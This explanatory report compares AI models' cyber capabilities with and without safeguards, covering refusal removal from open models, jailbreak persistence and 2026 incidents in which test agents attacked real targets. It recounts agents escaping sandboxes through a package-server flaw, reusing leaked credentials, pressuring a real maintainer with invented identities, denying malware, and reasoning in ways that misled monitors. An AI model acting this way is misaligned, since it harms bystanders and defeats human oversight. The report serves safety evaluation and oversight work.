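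A helpful-only model could even do worse on a long attack. Suppose the change in training lowered its chance of getting each step right from 99% to 98%. On a range with 32 steps in a row, its chance of finishing without a mistake would fall from 72% to 52%. A loss too small to notice on a quiz would cancel some or all of the benefit of never refusing. The safest approach is to test both versions and report the higher score, as Anthropic did for Opus 5 in biology.

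### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic has presented Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as one model with different safeguards, so comparing them is a natural way to measure the effect of the safeguards. Fable 5 is the public version. In a post about its cyber safeguards, Anthropic describes what the classifiers should block but gives no test scores.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
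| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, removing stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, moving between machines in a network | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow in general, but block a large share as a precaution |
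| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, apart from accidental blocks |

Most of the cyber tests in system cards and government reports, including ExploitBench and The Last Ones, fall into the high-risk category. If the classifiers work as Anthropic intends, Fable 5 should complete almost none of these tasks itself, so the gap between its score and Mythos 5's should be nearly as large as Mythos 5's whole score. The gap should be smaller on tests that count crashes or simple flaws, because Anthropic wants defenders to be able to look for those.

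A tester would also have to decide how to count rerouted requests. Anthropic passes most of Fable 5's cyber requests to the older Opus 4.8, which would probably have produced any exploit a customer obtained. That exploit would count toward a measurement of what the public can get, but not of Fable 5's own skill.

The line between the high-risk and low-risk categories depends partly on what other companies' models can do. Anthropic aims to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and is more willing to allow the rest. As competitors improve, more of this work should move into the permitted category. The measured gap between results with and without safeguards could then shrink even if Fable 5 hadn't changed and its safeguards were working as planned.

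The gap also depends on how cautious the company is. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made this "safety margin" wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wide margin would make the safeguards look effective in a test that includes only attacks. A tester would also have to include defensive work, such as patching, to measure how much of it the classifiers block by mistake.

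### Removing refusals from open models

Outsiders can test an open-weight model both with and without its safeguards. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) did this for Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which range from half a billion to 405 billion parameters. They tested each model as released, removed its refusals and tested it again. One method was to fine-tune the model on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Another, refusal ablation, edits the weights to suppress the internal signal associated with refusing, and needs no further training.

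The researchers measured knowledge and willingness separately. For knowledge they used multiple-choice questions about hacking that are harmless in themselves. Instead of waiting for an answer, they checked which of the four letters the model considered most probable, so that even a model about to refuse gave a usable result. For willingness they sent each model 516 openly harmful hacking requests and had another AI model judge whether it complied. They then multiplied the two:

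effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The "safety gap" is the difference between a model's accuracy multiplied by its compliance rate before and after its safeguards are removed. It is close to the safeguard gap, but it combines these two proxies instead of counting completed hacking tasks. The table gives the accuracy and compliance rates for the Llama models fine-tuned on the 51 harmful examples, and the gaps are calculated from those rates.

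| Llama model | Accuracy, before and after | Compliance, before and after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 36%, 35% | 3%, 60% | 0.20 |
| 3 billion | 40%, 39% | 3%, 50% | 0.18 |
| 8 billion | 46%, 44% | 1%, 80% | 0.35 |
| 70 billion (version 3.3) | 57%, 56% | 12%, 82% | 0.39 |
| 405 billion | 62%, 62% | 5%, 87% | 0.51 |

Fine-tuning greatly changed which requests the models would answer but barely changed their knowledge. Refusal ablation had an even larger effect on compliance in most of the models. The 8-billion-parameter Llama complied with 1% of the hacking requests before ablation and 98% after it, while its accuracy stayed at 46%. This is good evidence that refusal training kept these models from sharing their knowledge but did not remove it.

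The gap also grows with model size, apart from a small dip at 3 billion parameters. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that larger models pose a greater risk once someone removes their safeguards. Their formula probably understates the trend because it gives credit for guessing. A model that complied with every request and guessed at random among four answers would score 0.25, more than the fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model's 0.21. Rescaling accuracy so that guessing counts as zero makes the gap about 0.08 for the smallest Llama and 0.40 for the largest, a fivefold difference instead of a 2.5-fold one.

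The Qwen models originally refused less, so there were fewer refusals to remove. The largest complied with 21% of the hacking requests as released and 99% after ablation. The smallest complied with 73% as released, but fine-tuning on the harmful examples lowered that to 64%, which gives it a slightly negative gap. An "uncensored" version can therefore be less useful to an attacker than the original if the original rarely refused and the alteration damaged the model somewhat.

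The damage varied with the method. The researchers also asked the models 100 harmless trivia questions and had another AI model grade the answers. Fine-tuning on the harmful examples cut the 8-billion-parameter Llama's score from 93% to 70%, while ablation cut it to 92%. Fine-tuning cut the 405-billion-parameter model's score by only five points. None of these drops appeared in the multiple-choice results. To show that its helpful-only model is a fair stand-in for the ordinary one, a developer would therefore also need to compare the two on open-ended work.

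People can also remove safeguards without meaning to. When the researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama on 1,000 examples with only safe answers, its compliance with hacking requests rose from 1% to 84%. A company that adapts an open model for an innocent purpose could publish a reduced-safeguard version by accident.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they test whether a model can answer questions about hacking, not whether it can hack. A model may know what a technique is called and still be unable to carry it out over hundreds of commands. The formula also estimates knowledge from harmless questions and willingness from harmful ones, so it will overstate the danger if models know less about the harmful subjects, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. The experiments also don't cover filters outside the model, which provide much of the protection on closed models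 in 2026. The results support the view that refusal training can hide an ability, but the figures aren't a sound basis for estimating the gap for Astra or Mythos 5.

### Should developers publish both scores?

Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should publish results with and without safeguards because either set can mislead on its own. If the unrestricted model has dangerous skills but the public version reliably refuses harmful requests, a company might reasonably sell access to the public version while keeping the weights secure and unreleased. If the public version also complies with harmful requests, the company should fix the safeguards first. If the unrestricted model has no dangerous skills, weak refusals do little harm now, but they are a sign that the developer's methods may fail on a stronger successor.

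They illustrate this with chemistry questions put to four models from 2024. They had no access to unrestricted versions, so they estimated knowledge from harmless questions, much as in the toolkit. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o each answered 70% to 75% of the harmless questions correctly. But when the researchers asked 39 dangerous questions, GPT-4o complied with about half, and o1 with only 10% to 15%. The two models would have looked equally risky on a test of knowledge alone. With 39 questions, GPT-4o's compliance rate has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way, small enough to distinguish it from o1's.

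Some people object that a company needs only one convincing argument that a model is safe, so if it can show that the model lacks a dangerous skill, it doesn't also need to show that the model refuses to use it. Bowen and colleagues reply that tests should also help people plan for later models and for the worst case. The objection is now weaker for hacking, because OpenAI rates Astra at its highest level of cyber risk. OpenAI can no longer argue that the model lacks the skill, so its case for releasing Astra depends on the safeguards. The objection still has some force for small models that can't do much damage.

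Another objection is that tests can miss abilities that better prompts or tools would reveal. The paper's answer is to treat scores as lower bounds and leave a margin for error. That is sensible for each score separately but not for the gap between them, because the difference between two lower bounds isn't a lower bound on the true gap. Better tools could raise the unrestricted score and widen the gap, while a new jailbreak could raise the public score and narrow it. This is a good reason to publish both scores, not only the difference.

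Making a helpful-only model specially for testing also creates a target for theft. Bowen and colleagues think strict security can deal with this risk. A developer could avoid it by testing its ordinary model with the filters off, which requires no new weights, but any refusals by the model itself would still affect the score. Bowen and colleagues also accept that their proposal addresses deliberate misuse and largely leaves out models that might deceive their testers.

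They propose that, where details would help attackers, companies give full results to an approved government body and tell the public only whether a model had crossed a threshold. That would protect sensitive methods, but outsiders couldn't calculate the gap. Publishing completion rates by type of task, as OpenAI did for Daybreak Blue, reveals more and seems to give attackers little they can use.

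The second draft of the European Union's code of practice would have required companies to compare a model's risk with and without safeguards. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, did not explicitly require this comparison.

### How well the gap holds under attack

Tests of the public release are usually run as if a user who gets a refusal gives up. Attackers keep trying, so the gap between results with and without safeguards lasts only as long as the safeguards hold. UK AISI needed about six hours to find a general bypass for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI then changed them, but UK AISI didn't verify the final fix. The institute's testers are specialists who often have more access than a customer, so an ordinary criminal might have taken much longer. But a bypass that works across many requests has to be found only once, and anyone who obtained it could have had much of the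 help that the safeguards were meant to withhold.

OpenAI reports better results for Astra. It replayed known cyber jailbreaks against the model with all its safeguards on, and none produced a working exploit that met its criteria on ExploitBench. Systematic variations on established attacks also failed. Astra had scored 100% on the same benchmark in OpenAI's capability tests. Together, these results are the closest thing to a paired measurement of Astra's ability to write exploits, and they suggest that an attacker who relied on known tricks would get almost none of the ability measured in the capability tests.

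The comparison has weaknesses. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts it made or which version of Astra scored 100%. It also thinks the score may be too high, because the model may have learned about some of the flaws in training. More importantly, OpenAI's search for new jailbreaks found some, and it doesn't say how close they came to a complete exploit.

One part of that search used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing, equal to running a standard AI chip for about 23 years, not counting the models that played the attacker. The testers could also see Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which customers cannot. Four private firms had less help, though they did learn which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, and they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. These advantages make the results more reassuring, although a well-funded attacker can keep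 trying for as long as the model is available.

Astra's own refusals would not be enough to stop a persistent attacker. Without the outside filters, the model resisted 91.5% of OpenAI's hostile cyber prompts. If each prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and the filters would stop some of them, but an attacker who keeps trying can still have good odds against a model that resists most prompts.

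A model can also score well on such tests by refusing too much. GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's fastest and cheapest model in the same family, resisted 87.5% of the hostile cyber prompts, compared with 79.8% for the more capable GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests. SecureBio measured a similar trade-off in biology. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it answered 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

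Jailbreaks vary in how much they narrow the gap between a model with safeguards and the same model without them. Anthropic has proposed grading cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. The grade depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do gets a 0, regardless of the other factors.

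Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious just before then, when no other tool could find the flaw, but finding it today gives an attacker nothing new because every scanner already detects it. Both cases add one to a count of completed tasks, so the difference in that count with and without safeguards doesn't by itself show how much harm the safeguards prevent.

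## What went wrong in cyber tests run with safeguards off

In the summer of 2026, UK AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models in cyber tests had acted against real people or companies. Nobody had told the models to attack anything outside the exercises. To measure the models' hacking skill, the testers had switched off filters that might also have stopped the models from attacking the wrong targets.

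### UK AISI's exercise in July

UK AISI ran seven models 122 times in total to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. According to OpenAI, the agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. The prompt listed the networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits. UK AISI had disabled the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents internet access so they could download tools.

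On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped the runs within about an hour. UK AISI reviewed the records and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs.

The most serious actions came from an agent running on Mythos 5, which tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It seems to have mistaken the project for part of the exercise. The agent invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and sent harmful messages and files to real people. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it. A diagram from UK AISI's technical report, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), shows the agent planning to delay a supporting comment from a second fake account so that the comment would look independent.

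The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But a suspicious member of the public ran the code in an isolated environment, to which the agent briefly had access. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute called this incident its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions. UK AISI concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

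GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were less serious. In one, it used a login token that another company's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside services. In the other, it made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. The server held attack code meant for software in the range. The setup didn't work, and OpenAI says there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server.

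### What the rates can and can't show

Many of the 19 actions came from one agent's long effort, so it is fairer to compare the models by run than by action. UK AISI gives the number of runs for Mythos 5 and Sol, and subtracting these from the total gives the rest.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
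| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Chance alone would produce a gap this large between Mythos 5 and Sol about 2% of the time if the runs were independent, but they weren't. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and material it had left behind. Sol's one bad run also relied on a token left by another agent. The other five models averaged about nine runs each, which is too few to rule out misbehavior in any of them. A model that misbehaved in 10% of its runs would still show no misbehavior in nine runs about 39% of the time.

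UK AISI kept the classifiers off throughout the exercise, so these rates don't show how much their absence contributed. With the classifiers on, Mythos 5's 21% might have fallen to zero, or some agents might still have got past them.

UK AISI gives several other causes. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. The institute thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but in some runs the agent had all the instructions it needed and still broke the rules. The agents had open internet access, and UK AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. It also hadn't told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet, or that they shouldn't deceive people.

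UK AISI described the agents as models with alignment training, so they were probably not helpful-only. Any refusal training they still had may have been irrelevant, because UK AISI's request was legitimate and the harm came from how the agents tried to fulfil it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during internal tests that included ExploitGym. OpenAI mentioned only reduced cyber refusals in its first disclosure, but later said in a technical report that the models ran without its deployed cyber safeguards, its system prompts (standing instructions that come before a user's messages) and its automatic review systems. It had also turned off the production classifiers for ExploitGym. These protections all sit outside the model's weights, so this fits a classifiers-off configuration better than a helpful-only model.

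GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI describes as comparable to Sol in scale. OpenAI never intended to release that model, so there is no public version to compare it with.

The agents reached the internet because OpenAI's isolation failed. They were supposed to get software only through an internal package server, but they exploited a previously unknown flaw in that server. They then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online, and used them to get into Hugging Face's production systems, apparently looking for solutions to their test. They ran their own code there and downloaded four private code repositories.

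The first sign of trouble came on 8 May, when an agent in a training run tried to break into the package server to get online files it needed for a spreadsheet but couldn't open. Within days, agents were leaving each other notes on the server. By 26 May some had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed around then. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about a cyber test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' activity took the server down on 4 July. OpenAI made fixes and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

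OpenAI accepts that it could have responded sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

### Anthropic's four incidents

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during cyber tests. In August it found another case, from January. In all four cases, Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic says the models ran without "the cyber safeguards that ship with our released models", and that this is standard for such tests. This also sounds like a configuration with the classifiers turned off.

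| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation |
| Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
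| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated outside accounts | Decided it was on a replica of the whole internet, then stopped when it realised otherwise |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth |

In July Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had written that the internet was simulated. Anthropic later decided it had trusted what they wrote too much. It reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and changed the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real had little effect on the model's actions, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the earlier context, they were much more likely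 to recognise a real system. Anthropic now thinks the model was interpreting evidence in ways that let it continue.

Opus 4.7 did better in the same kind of experiment. It went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it.

One outside partner built all four exercises. It was probably Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July about a very similar incident. A misconfiguration had connected a test to the internet, and the fictional target's name matched a real domain, so an OpenAI model attacked a real website. The model exploited a basic flaw, then found and used credentials for the site. Irregular paused the tests, and OpenAI says the firm also reported related incidents involving other labs' models in the same testing environment. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* says Meta later made a similar admission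 about its own AI.

### Would the filters have stopped the attacks?

Anthropic came closest to comparing these tests with the same tests run with safeguards on. It replayed the records of its first three incidents through protections that had been absent at the time, including its cyber classifiers and the "auto mode" check in its coding product, which reviews an agent's actions before they happen. It also tried a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards.

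| Protection | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, share of turns flagged | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Auto mode, share of actions blocked | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Later monitoring, would it have flagged the incident? | Probably not | Yes | Yes |

One flagged turn is enough for the classifiers to end a session, so they would have stopped all three attacks. But when Anthropic gave them the full record, the classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. They would have ended the tests before the models had done anything wrong. If UK AISI had run its exercise with classifiers on, it might also have ended early, which would have prevented the unsanctioned actions but also any measurement of skill.

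This makes the classifiers a poor safety measure for capability tests, even though they would have prevented the harm. Testers need a safeguard that lets a model attack the simulated network but nothing else. Anthropic has since built monitors to block attempts to leave a test environment, and says they reliably catch the behaviour seen in these incidents.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning can be misled by it. The later monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's claims to be in a simulation led it to conclude that no real harm was happening. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

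### GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that existing tests had already shown that models with disabled safeguards could carry out such an attack. Those tests measured how well a model could attack when told to, and were much less informative about whether it would attack something nobody had asked it to.

UK AISI measured how often Astra carried out supply-chain attacks it had not been asked for. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker compromises software that the real target relies on. The tests were fully simulated, so no real person or project was at risk. AISI published the results on 28 September, and its list of posts summarises them as showing that Astra does this more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, with its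 cyber classifiers off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on an out-of-scope target in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order, with Astra behaving better than Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also reports in its system card that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for serious misbehaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Socket complains that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the less flattering outside findings, although the system card describes simulated supply-chain attacks and fake identities.

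Both sets of results could be right, because a model can stick to a clearly marked target and still look for an indirect route when the direct one fails. Skill may also explain part of the gap in UK AISI's figures. A model has to be good at hacking to complete a supply-chain attack, and Sol may have tried and failed more often. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the card that the absence of observed failures doesn't show that Astra is reliable in other settings.

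### Test artefact or warning?

Some of this behaviour is clearly a product of the tests, because the models had instructions to hack, many hours to do it, and no filters. Willison found UK AISI's results "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and disabled classifiers. Anthropic thinks similar behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to conduct a cyberattack, and UK AISI has seen no clear sign of it outside testing.

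Anthropic's later experiments give this view some support. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that could not be solved within the rules, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively. In every harmful run, the model had written that the systems or people it was dealing with were fake. This was true, so these runs are weaker evidence of recklessness than an attack on a real company would be. The software playing the other side was also meant to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates.

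But hacking instructions can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's agents first tried to get around their restrictions while filling in a spreadsheet. Anthropic also gave its models ordinary software tasks that they couldn't finish without testing the limits of a simulated sandbox (the isolated environment that contains an agent). Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs and Opus 5 in 15%, while Mythos 5.1 never did. Some of the cyber incidents also involved tasks that the model couldn't complete within the rules, and people set such tasks by accident in ordinary work too.

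Training seems to affect a model's behavior a good deal. Anthropic built a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack, and none of its production models carried it out. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking (scoring well through a shortcut) carried out the attack in 38% of runs. An ordinary model with its classifiers off may therefore behave very differently from an equally skilled experimental one.

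The percentages depend so heavily on the test that they are weak evidence of how the models would behave for a customer using the public release. They are more relevant to the settings UK AISI worries about, where capable agents do internal research or have privileged access. Researchers inside a company use models before release, sometimes without the production filters, and vetted defenders use trusted-access configurations. Those conditions are much closer to those of the tests where these incidents happened.

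### What testers changed

UK AISI used to give models internet access by default in its cyber ranges, but now requires staff to justify it. In August it said it was adding finer network controls, live monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions, and checks that each task can be solved within the rules.

OpenAI tested Astra offline on an updated version of ExploitGym that also stops models from installing software during a run. Irregular reported that its tests of Astra had no public internet access. Internally, OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints and began monitoring every run in which an Astra model uses tools, with staff on call to stop a run. It also promised to review how it agrees on the scope of tests with outside testers, including internet access, lowered safeguards and the conditions for stopping.

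Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had temporarily halted external cyber evaluations. Outside partners must now meet stricter requirements before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Anthropic has also added a hacking task that has no permitted solution to its pre-release tests.

Tighter controls can make tests less realistic. UK AISI had allowed internet access because real attackers have it, and a model that can't download a tool may do worse than it would in a real attack. But an offline model also can't look up the answers. Scores from before and after the summer of 2026 may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the models' skill.

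Some outside reviewers have had more freedom to investigate than others. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, to examine the Hugging Face incident, and they published a 91-page analysis. But according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI limited them to events between 7 and 13 July, which excludes the warning signs in May and June. Anthropic's agreement with METR lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, but Anthropic says METR can have as long as it needs.

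UK AISI also planned a METR review of its own incident, and in August the two were still working out the scope. AISI published its investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour on 23 October, but its list of posts up to 26 October doesn't include a review by METR.
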